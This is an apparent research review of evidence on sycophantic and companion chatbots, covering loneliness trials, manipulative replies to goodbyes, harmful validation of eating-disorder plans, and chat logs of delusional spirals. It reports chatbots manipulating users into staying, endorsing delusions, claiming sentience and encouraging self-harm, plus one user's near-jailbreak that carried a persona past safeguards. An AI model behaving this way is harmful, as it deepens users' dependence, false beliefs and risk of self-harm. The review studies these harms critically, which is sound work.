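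To show that the effect of a chatbot's style grows with use, researchers have to test whether trends over time differ between styles. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) tracked how often people turned to an AI for answers to subjective personal questions over three weeks, and found no difference between the trends for a sycophantic AI and a balanced one (p = 0.99). Use rose with both, although the rise was statistically significant only with the sycophantic AI (p = 0.03, compared with p = 0.19 for the balanced one).

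The table lists the results relevant to growth, including those from *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of an AI programme designed to support students' mental health.

| Trial | Groups compared | Measure | Gap over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Friendly and cold chatbots | How engaging the chatbot was | Narrowed from 11 points to 4 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Friendly and cold chatbots | Separation distress | Widened, while distress rose mainly in the last week |
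| Kirk and colleagues | Emotional and political topics | Reliance on the chatbot | Widened from 7 points to 10 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Emotional and political topics | Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | Widened from 4 points to 9 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming and neutral AIs | Feeling understood by the AI | Widened slightly |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming and neutral AIs | Asking AI instead of close others | Appeared early, then persisted |
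| Akbulut and colleagues | AIs with and without personal information | Closeness to the AI | No change, as closeness rose in every group |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | AI programme and control | Positive mood | Widened from *d* = 0.23 in week 4 to 0.33 in week 6 |

In the first three trials, the gaps that widened were in how much people missed the chatbot, relied on it, confided in it and felt understood by it. None were in people's health or their relationships with other people. Closeness to a chatbot isn't harmful in itself, but it could lead to harm, for instance if people who rely on a chatbot more stop asking anyone else.

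The two largest trials found opposite trends in how understood people feel over time. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this feeling grew over three weeks with both the affirming and the neutral AI. Kirk and colleagues found that it declined with every version of their chatbot, and fastest with the friendliest. The trials used different models and questions, and half of the participants in Kirk's trial were discussing politics, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

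People who discussed their feelings with a chatbot for a month had slightly worse emotional health at the end, while a single session on the same topics had no such effect. This is the best evidence that harm accumulates, but Kirk and colleagues measured emotional health only at the beginning and end of the month, so nobody knows whether the gap was still growing. People in the single-session trial also answered a month after the conversation, by which time a short-lived effect would have disappeared. The difference in emotional health came from the subject of the conversation, and the chatbot's friendliness had no effect on it.

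No trial has shown that harm from affirmation accumulates. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is unknown whether the effects they found would intensify or level off over months or years. Three weeks and 12 conversations may be too little to tell, especially since detecting a change in a gap takes more data than detecting the gap. The trial of the mental-health programme detected a growing effect within six weeks, but the effect was a benefit. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, and it fell faster among students who had the programme.

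Longer follow-up studies lack random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI about a year apart and found that sustained use was associated with lower well-being, but again it is unclear which came first.

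## Evidence from companion apps

A companion app is a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI are the best known. Their users get far more affection and validation than someone who asks ChatGPT about a spreadsheet, and many have had it for years. Half of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed had been on the app for more than a year, much longer than any trial has lasted. But these apps attract lonely people, so a user's troubles may have started before the first conversation.

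### What a companion app adds

A companion app provides a consistent character with a name, a personality and often a face and voice, whereas a general assistant handles whatever task comes up. Companion apps sell affection. Replika, for example, advertises itself as "the AI companion who cares" and lets paying users set it to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend.

Memory makes the character seem to know the user. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) built memory into Jessie, a companion for their experiments. After every ten messages from the user, GPT-4 summarised in at most 200 words what the user had revealed, such as worries about work. The software then gave the model this summary along with the recent messages. If the user went silent for two minutes, the software prompted Jessie to check in. Commercial companions also start conversations, with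 questions such as "Are you mad at me?"

Suppose the woman who insulted her sister over the birthday dinner had told a companion app about it. A general assistant might take her side once, but the companion could ask the next evening whether her sister had phoned, claim to have been thinking about the woman all day, and bring up an earlier quarrel in which her sister had also behaved badly. Each message would be ordinary sympathy, but together they would give her a reason to tell the companion about her next quarrel too.

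The replies also encourage people to open up. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) ran an emotion classifier on 1,674 Replika replies. It labelled 40% as mainly curious and 21% as mainly caring, and found almost no disapproval. Curious questions prompt people to disclose more, and caring answers reward them for doing so. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who used Character.AI more intensively at the start were confiding in it more and using it more for companionship a year later, even after the team adjusted for their initial levels of both.

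Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which depend on people coming back. General assistants sell subscriptions too, so their dependence on returning users differs only in degree.

### Relief from loneliness

People feel less lonely after talking to a companion app. In two experiments, De Freitas and colleagues asked people to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after a 15-minute activity.

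| Experiment | Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chatting with an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| 2023 | Chatting with a stranger | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| 2023 | Using YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| 2023 | Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |
| 2024 | Chatting with an AI companion | 36.3 | 27.5 |
| 2024 | Chatting with an unemotional AI assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 |
| 2024 | Using a chatbot limited to sums, unit conversion and grammar | 36.6 | 37.1 |

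The 2023 experiment was small, with 37 to 58 people in each of these groups. The team excluded about half of its recruits, mostly because of a confusing question about the procedure, although including them didn't change the results.

The 2024 experiment is stronger. It had 1,381 participants, and all three chatbots ran on GPT-4 and differed mainly in their instructions. The companion reduced loneliness more than the assistant did (*d* = 0.38), and feeling heard was the main statistical explanation. The attentive manner that raises worries about dependence therefore also comforts people. The gap between Replika and ChatGPT is probably smaller than in this experiment, because the experiment's assistant had instructions to avoid anything personal.

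To see whether the relief lasts, the same team had 314 people talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported their loneliness each day. Loneliness fell by an average of about 6 points during each chat. But over the week it also fell gradually in the group with no companion, and it fell no faster in the group with one. The companion group's scores before each day's chat averaged 36.6, while the other group scored between 33.1 and 37.1 on the second, third and fifth days. So the relief had probably worn off by the next day.

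Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and improved students' mood more than the journal did, but it was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness.

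The comparison between Sam and a human partner slightly favored the human. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on attachment to companions, points out that the paired students had briefly met in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Neither objection affects the comparison between Sam and the journal.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. 155 people finished, enough to reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.45 or more, so the trial rules out a large benefit or harm but not a small one.

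After one week and after two, the Replika group wished more strongly for someone to talk to than the word-game group did, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the study. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but their scores on the social health questionnaire showed no such pattern. This is a reason to be cautious about users' own accounts of what a companion app has done for them.

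Many of those accounts are positive. De Freitas and colleagues found that about a fifth of Replika's app-store reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's, and that 89% of those Replika reviews were positive. They also cite a survey by Maples and colleagues (2024), in which students who used Replika were lonelier than the average student and felt strongly supported by the app. Reviews and surveys of current users miss most of the people who tried a companion and gave up on it. Still, even an evening's comfort matters to someone who has nobody to call, and the UBC team suggests that isolated older people might benefit more than students, who are surrounded by other people.

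### Replies to a goodbye

The clearest evidence that companies' incentives affect how companion apps talk comes from the apps' replies when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to keep the user there. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, some hinted at something the user would miss, and others described the companion as distressed or, in role-play, as physically holding the user back.

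| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average of the first five apps, while the rate across all 1,200 goodbyes was 31%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and sold no paid extras at the time. Its score shows that a companion app can let users leave. The audit can't show whether the other companies asked for this behaviour or it emerged from training.

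Most conversations end without a goodbye because users just stop typing. In data from three chatbots, one of them Flourish, 12% to 23% of conversations included a goodbye. If those rates hold for the other five apps, users meet one of these tactics in very roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. The share may be higher for heavy users, since people said goodbye more often in longer conversations.

In an experiment to measure the tactics' effects, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. When the companion replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When it replied that it had one more thing to say first, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. With the other four tactics, people stayed for 42 to 63 seconds.

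When the companion hinted that it had more to say, people stayed longer out of curiosity. Some of the messages they sent after other tactics were angry. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. Among people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite. One participant reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

An extra minute or so is a small harm, and the experiment did not measure loneliness or dependence. Participants had also known the companion for only 15 minutes. In a further experiment, the tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, so they may not benefit the companies in the long run. But the extra messages would count as success in engagement data, so a developer who trained a companion to prolong conversations could unintentionally reward it for using guilt and suspense.

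### Dependence and grief

For some users, attachment to a companion app becomes a burden. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed posts about mental health on r/Replika, a Reddit forum for users of the Replika app, and described harms from emotional dependence on the app. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) cite the study as evidence that users can come to feel responsible for the AI.

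Users feel no such responsibility toward most other habit-forming products, such as slot machines. A user who believes that a companion suffers when left alone has a reason to return even after the conversations stop being enjoyable. Messages such as "I exist solely for you", one of the farewells in the experiment above, strengthen that belief. Posts on a forum for enthusiasts can show what dependence is like but not how many users develop it.

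Attachment also leaves users exposed to the company's decisions. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported reactions resembling grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature in 2023. A software update can change a companion overnight for thousands of people, which doesn't happen with human partners. The users' reactions show that the attachment was strong, but not that they would have been better off without their companions, since people also grieve for things that were good for them. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants grew sadder about losing their chatbot as the end approached, even though the researchers had assigned it to them.

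### Supportive replies to dangerous plans

Validation can do direct harm when the user is planning something dangerous. Juneja and Lomidze tested this on Replika with nine invented users. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and the ninth was an incel, a member of an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. A clinical psychologist helped select the descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash played each user, first in introductory conversation and then in scenarios designed to bring out risky topics. GPT-5 labelled each of Replika's replies by type and as harmful or harmless, and its harm labels matched human labels 87% of the time.

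About one reply in seven was harmful. The rate was highest for the eating-disorder personas, at 26.6%, followed by 14.5% for post-traumatic stress, 11.6% for depression and just over 7% for the other two groups. When one persona said it felt guilty about eating and planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika answered, "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what."

Replika supported or mirrored the user in 91% of all its replies and in about 235 of the 237 harmful ones. Because supportive replies were so common, most harmful replies would have been supportive even if support made no difference. However, about 15% of supportive replies were harmful, compared with 2 of the 152 replies that stayed neutral, changed the subject or set a limit. This comparison is partly circular, because a reply that endorses a dangerous plan counts as supportive almost by definition. The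 finding is best read as a description of how Replika fails, which is by going along with the user and hardly ever by being hostile.

Replika gave no harmful replies when a persona expressed active thoughts of suicide, and few when one described self-harm as a way of coping. But in the four eating-disorder scenarios, between 44% and 62.5% of its replies were harmful. The app may have safeguards for open talk of suicide that aren't triggered by a plan to skip meals, especially when the user presents it as self-discipline.

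These rates don't reflect ordinary use, because the scenarios steered every conversation towards danger. Each scenario's percentage is based on at most a few dozen replies from one or two conversations. The personas were also language models, which may stick to a theme more persistently than a person would. When the team repeated the test on Character.AI, 35.7% of replies were harmful, so the problem is not limited to Replika.

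### Lonely users and loneliness caused by use

Surveys of companion users mix the effect of using these apps with selection, the tendency of lonely people to choose them. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, an earlier paper by the team that ran the year-long survey, reports on a survey of 1,131 adult users of Character.AI. People who used it mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower on the team's well-being scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70) than equally intensive users with other motives. They also tended to have fewer close friends and relatives, which points to selection.

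Heavier use in itself was associated with higher well-being, though not among people who came mainly for companionship. The measure of heavy use included pride in using the chatbots, which may account for some of the link, and the link disappeared among the 237 people whose conversations the team analysed. In the paper's coefficients, the link between heavy use in general and higher well-being was clearest among people with few close ties, whereas Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks.

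Following the same people over time helps to show whether chatbot use makes people lonelier or lonelier people turn to chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The better measure therefore supports the second explanation, and the evidence for the first rests on one question. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, and Folk warned 404 Media against calling the pattern a spiral, because something else in people's lives could be driving both changes.

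The title of the year-long follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, *Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction*, overstates its results. How much people used Character.AI at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. The negative link was indirect, through their use at the follow-up. Heavy users at that point spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying these two links gives an indirect association of only about 0.02 standard deviations.

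The team measured in-person contact only at the follow-up, at the same time as the chatbot use and well-being it was supposed to link. Something else, such as a move to a new city, could explain all three. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned, and those with lower initial well-being were more likely to return. The team corrected for this statistically, but that can't fully make up for losing 63% of the sample.

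The evidence for selection is good, but the evidence that companions make the average adult lonelier is weak. The randomised trials found no such effect within three weeks. They enrolled only adults and university students, even though teenagers use these apps heavily. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support.

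### How far the findings apply to general assistants

Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots overlap in practice. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared users of ChatGPT and Replika and found overlapping uses and surprisingly similar personalities and mental health. People may also underreport companionship. Under 12% of the Character.AI users in the first survey named it as their main reason for using the app, but just over half described their chatbots in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", according to Stanford HAI. Pew's finding that 4% of American adults say they use chatbots for companionship could therefore be an underestimate, although people on an app full of characters are more likely to use such words than people on ChatGPT.

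The findings on manipulative farewells and grief over a lost persona depend most on features specific to companion apps. The farewell audit left out general assistants, so its 37% figure isn't evidence of how ChatGPT or Claude responds to a goodbye. The loneliness results apply partly to general assistants. A warm assistant would probably comfort people more than the cold one in the 2024 experiment did, but the comfort would probably be just as hard to sustain.

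The failure in the eating-disorder scenarios transfers most easily to general assistants, because a chatbot can treat a harmful plan as a personal goal and encourage it without having a companion persona, a romance with the user or any memory of earlier conversations. General assistants also tend to endorse what users propose, but they may have better safeguards. Testing them with the same user personas would show how often they make this mistake.

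## How ordinary agreement contributes to severe harm

Replika failed its user by agreeing with a plan to stop eating. Some of the worst outcomes linked to general assistants seem to involve the same habit of agreeing, kept up over much longer conversations. In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) recount his case and report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 others.

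Researchers call such an episode a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce an increasingly false belief. A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. It is one symptom of psychosis, which can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thought. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) note that most reported cases involve delusions without the other symptoms, so some researchers object to the popular label "AI psychosis".

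### How a conversation feeds a belief

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister starts to wonder whether her sister forgot the birthday dinner on purpose. The belief could then grow in four steps:

1. She offers the idea tentatively, asking the chatbot whether it might have been deliberate.
2. The chatbot affirms the idea and elaborates on it. It praises her instincts and adds that people sometimes "forget" things to show contempt.
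3. She returns the next evening with more conviction. She now treats the contempt as a fact, and mentions that her mother took her sister's side.
4. The conversation history tilts the next reply. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, which now includes its own earlier agreement. A reply that casts the mother as an accomplice fits that history better than one that returns to the original doubt.

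None of these steps requires a jailbreak, and every reply would pass a refusal test. Au Yeung and colleagues report that most known cases began with harmless everyday use and drifted gradually.

### The chat logs of 19 people

The best record of real delusional spirals is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many of these people came from a support group. Where the team could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

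The team defined 28 kinds of message, such as a chatbot endorsing a delusion, and had a Gemini model label all the messages. Its labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time on a test sample.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy (the paper's introduction says more than 80%). The category is broad enough to include restating what the user has just said, which a good therapist also does. The chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages. But in 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, which is much harder to defend. One chatbot told a user that their insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". In 21.2% of messages, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

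After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Declarations of love may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also both write more and draw out more affection. Users often expressed romantic interest first, and the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it in the three messages after a user had done so.

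Some of these conversations ended in outputs that any safety tester would count as failures. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. It encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users voiced them. One participant died by suicide. Sustained agreement can therefore lead to a rare failure even when no one attacks the model. One user did come close to jailbreaking it, by asking for a "ritualistic" message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite safeguards and then pasting that message into new conversations.

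The team chose these logs because they involved harm, and left out any without evidence of delusions. The logs can therefore show that spirals happen and what the chatbots wrote, in what order, but not how common spirals are or whether sycophancy makes them more likely. That would take a comparison with people who used the same models and came to no harm. If GPT-4o was also sycophantic in 70% of its messages to contented users, the rate of sycophancy would not distinguish the two groups.

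### Who influences whom

The chatbots in the logs may have merely echoed people who would have become deluded anyway. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested this on almost the same data in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, by checking whether a chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's later ones, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict.

In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will also be delusional, and this influence fades with every turn. Influence can flow along four pathways:

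| Pathway | Strength of one message | Turns until half the influence fades | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and averages are in log-odds. An average of 0.38 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 1.5, and 1.09 multiplies them by about 3.

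The model fitted the data much better when it included chatbots' influence on users. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users lasted longer. On average, though, the strongest influence was the chatbot's on itself, meaning that once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it.

Mehta and colleagues distinguish this self-consistency from sycophancy. If they are right, a chatbot that flattered less could still sustain a spiral. To stop it, the chatbot would also need to notice and retract what it had already written.

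The evidence suggests mutual influence, but one side's messages can predict the other's without causing them. Both sides may send delusional messages for some time after a conversation turns to mysticism, even if neither is persuading the other. The model that labelled each message was also given the three messages before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have affected how it labelled the user's answer. By the human raters' standard, about a third of the user messages it flagged were false alarms.

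*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) isolated the last step of the loop, the effect of conversation history on the next reply. It gave newer models 589 excerpts from 18 of these users' conversations and scored what each model wrote next. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate at which models discouraged harm by about the same amount. It had no clear effect on sycophancy. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

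Newer models can do much better. GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies 15.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o on the same excerpts. The original replies scored 86.2%, but the team had picked the excerpts for their harmful replies, so 50.3% is the fairer baseline. A version of Grok 4.20 still gave delusional replies about 70% of the time. The team scored each new reply and then discarded it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the users would have spiralled with a better model.

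### Selected evidence and a rational user

Chandra and colleagues argue that even a person who is neither careless nor ill could fall into a spiral. They simulate an ideal Bayesian reasoner, someone who adjusts her confidence exactly as the laws of probability require.

In their example, the user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which they are, and starts out at 50% confidence either way. Each round of conversation has four steps:

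1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and may invent it.
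4. The user updates her confidence, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Evidence of danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5). Bayes' rule therefore gives

new odds of danger = old odds × 1.5

after each alarming report, and old odds ÷ 1.5 after each reassuring one. From even odds, one alarming report takes her to 60%, and three take her to 77%. Twelve in a row multiply the odds by about 130 and leave her more than 99% sure of something false.

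An impartial chatbot is unlikely to produce such a run, because only 40% of its reports are alarming. Now take a sycophantic chatbot that never lies. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, it can find a true alarming item among the two unless both are reassuring, so it succeeds 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of the time. When she says they are safe, it has to report something alarming only if both items are, which happens (2/5)² = 16% of the time. If *q* is her confidence that vaccines are dangerous, then

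chance of an alarming report = 0.64*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*)

At *q* = 0.5 this is 40%, the same as with the impartial chatbot, but it passes 50% once she is about 71% confident. From then on, the next report is more likely to push her further from the truth than back towards it, even though every report is true. Three more alarming reports than reassuring ones are enough to take her past that point. This can happen because the chatbot supports what she has just said and the early reports happen to be mostly alarming, even though the chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything.

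The team simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This happened in half the conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic and free to invent evidence. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, it happened more often than with an impartial chatbot. Forbidding the chatbot to lie made it rarer but did not prevent it.

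Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often. She spiralled much less. A moderately sycophantic chatbot still misled her more often than an impartial one did, but she could recognise extreme sycophancy. A chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous for her than one that invented false ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

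The simulation shows that a spiral doesn't require irrationality, but it leaves out much of ordinary life, such as the doctors, friends and newspapers a user could consult. The simulated user would also abandon her belief given enough contrary evidence, whereas a person with a delusion, by definition, would not. The model therefore better explains how someone becomes confidently wrong than how someone becomes psychotic. It could describe the first weeks of a case like Torres's, but it could not explain why he kept believing after he came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy.

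### Distorted beliefs in ordinary Claude conversations

Neither chat logs chosen for harm nor simulations can show how often this happens. Sharma, McCain and colleagues came closer with their 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. Before grading them, they screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent, so their cases come from people who weren't trying to misuse the model. They looked for three kinds of distortion:

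- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance because Claude confirms a suspicion it cannot check.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user hands moral judgments to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for instance by sending a partner messages that Claude has written.

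Another Claude model graded each kind as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Sycophancy or an uncorrected minor error counted as mild reality distortion, and confirming a delusion counted as severe. Severe reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe distortion of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. These rates are approximate. The grader's scores fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

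They also measure the potential for harm. The team found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that a user had acted inconsistently with their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably underestimates, since the team saw each conversation in isolation and many people would never return to report what happened.

The cases of reality distortion resemble the loop described above. Claude most often validated what the user already believed and rarely invented facts. In some cases it answered claims of surveillance or divine identity with "CONFIRMED". Users then built on this validation, and most of these conversations escalated. The other two kinds of distortion usually stayed at a steady level, as users came back with question after question.

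Users generally rated distorted conversations favourably. Ratings fell below average when users had acted against their own values, often because they regretted doing so, but stayed above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief.

The team's test of a reward model was less worrying than these ratings. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, using the reward model to pick the best of 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed the share of disempowering ones. But such a reward model would also do little to correct a chatbot that already tended to give such replies.

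### Cause, trigger or accompaniment

Clinicians disagree about what a chatbot contributes when a user becomes psychotic. It might cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, set off an episode in someone already vulnerable, or only supply the subject matter for an illness that would have developed anyway.

The last view has historical support, since patients have long built new technology, including radio and television, into their delusions. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) stress that the content of delusions follows the surrounding culture. On this view, a patient who believes that ChatGPT is a god might once have believed that the radio was sending them messages. But a radio can't answer a listener or help them develop a theory, as a chatbot can. This difference is the main reason to think that chatbots could contribute more to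 delusions than earlier technologies did.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who developed delusions while using a chatbot. Her doctors believe the case shows that such delusions can arise in people who have never been psychotic, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. But PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* adds that she had depression and anxiety, took prescription stimulants and had a family history of mental health problems, so she may have been vulnerable even though this was her first episode.

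In other cases the chatbot clearly didn't cause the illness. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, report on a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. His doctors learned only after six weeks of treatment, which had brought limited improvement, that he was spending most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot may have made him harder to treat.

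Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients and identified 28 cases of AI psychosis, or about 1 in 7,700 patients, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). This is a rough estimate and probably too low, since doctors often don't ask about chatbots. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot, which supports the view that AI is sometimes only the subject of a delusion.

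*“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the 28 patients with AI psychosis were having their first psychotic episode, a larger share than among the patients whose contact with AI was neutral or unrecorded. This is consistent with chatbots setting off new illness, but also with the less alarming explanation that people with strange new experiences turn to a chatbot to make sense of them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out that people in a first episode often searched the web for the same purpose. Even if this explanation is right, the chatbot's answer matters, because a sycophantic chatbot may confirm the delusion, while a search engine returns a list of pages.

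OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, about 560,000 people in 2025, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But among 800 million users, many would be psychotic or manic in any given week without a chatbot, so the estimate doesn't settle the question either. The timing of cases doesn't settle it because, although most of the Vanderbilt cases date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were growing over the same period.

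The middle position, that a chatbot can trigger or worsen psychosis in a vulnerable person, fits the evidence best. In University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis*, a psychiatrist compares a chatbot that reinforces negative thoughts to familiar triggers such as a strong drug or a breakup. A trigger is still a cause if the person would otherwise have stayed well, or fallen ill years later. But nobody has shown that this happened in the known cases, and researchers can't ethically assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that endorses their delusions. Au Yeung and colleagues want doctors to ask about chatbot use in every new case of psychosis, as they already do about drugs. That would at least produce a set of cases that journalists and support groups hadn't selected.

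## Weighing small common harms against rare severe ones

Better records of psychosis among chatbot users would show how often the worst outcomes happen. Researchers would still need a common measure to tell whether those outcomes do more harm in total than the small effects that trials have found in ordinary users, and how either compares with the weapons and cyberattacks that safety teams worry about most.

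### Expected harm

The usual measure is expected harm:

expected harm = people exposed × probability of harm × severity

Probability here means the increase in risk caused by exposure, since some people would have come to the same harm anyway. Severity needs a unit, such as years of healthy life lost, that can be used to compare very different outcomes.

Some invented numbers show how the comparison works. Suppose 100 million people each lose the equivalent of one good day a year to flattering chatbots. Together they lose about 274,000 years of life, which is as bad as roughly 6,800 deaths if a typical death takes away 40 years. Now suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses a chatbot to build a weapon that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, so flattery is the bigger problem. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected toll rises to 10,000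 deaths a year and the weapon is the bigger problem. Nobody knows the chance of such an attack, or the number of good days lost, well enough to say which case we are in.

The formula also treats enough trivial losses as equivalent to a death. Many people reject that on principle, because they wouldn't let one person die to spare any number of others a bad afternoon. They will rank weapons above flattery however many people flattery affects, as long as each person loses only a little. But they would still have to count any suicides and psychotic episodes that chatbots cause.

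### Rose's argument about small risks

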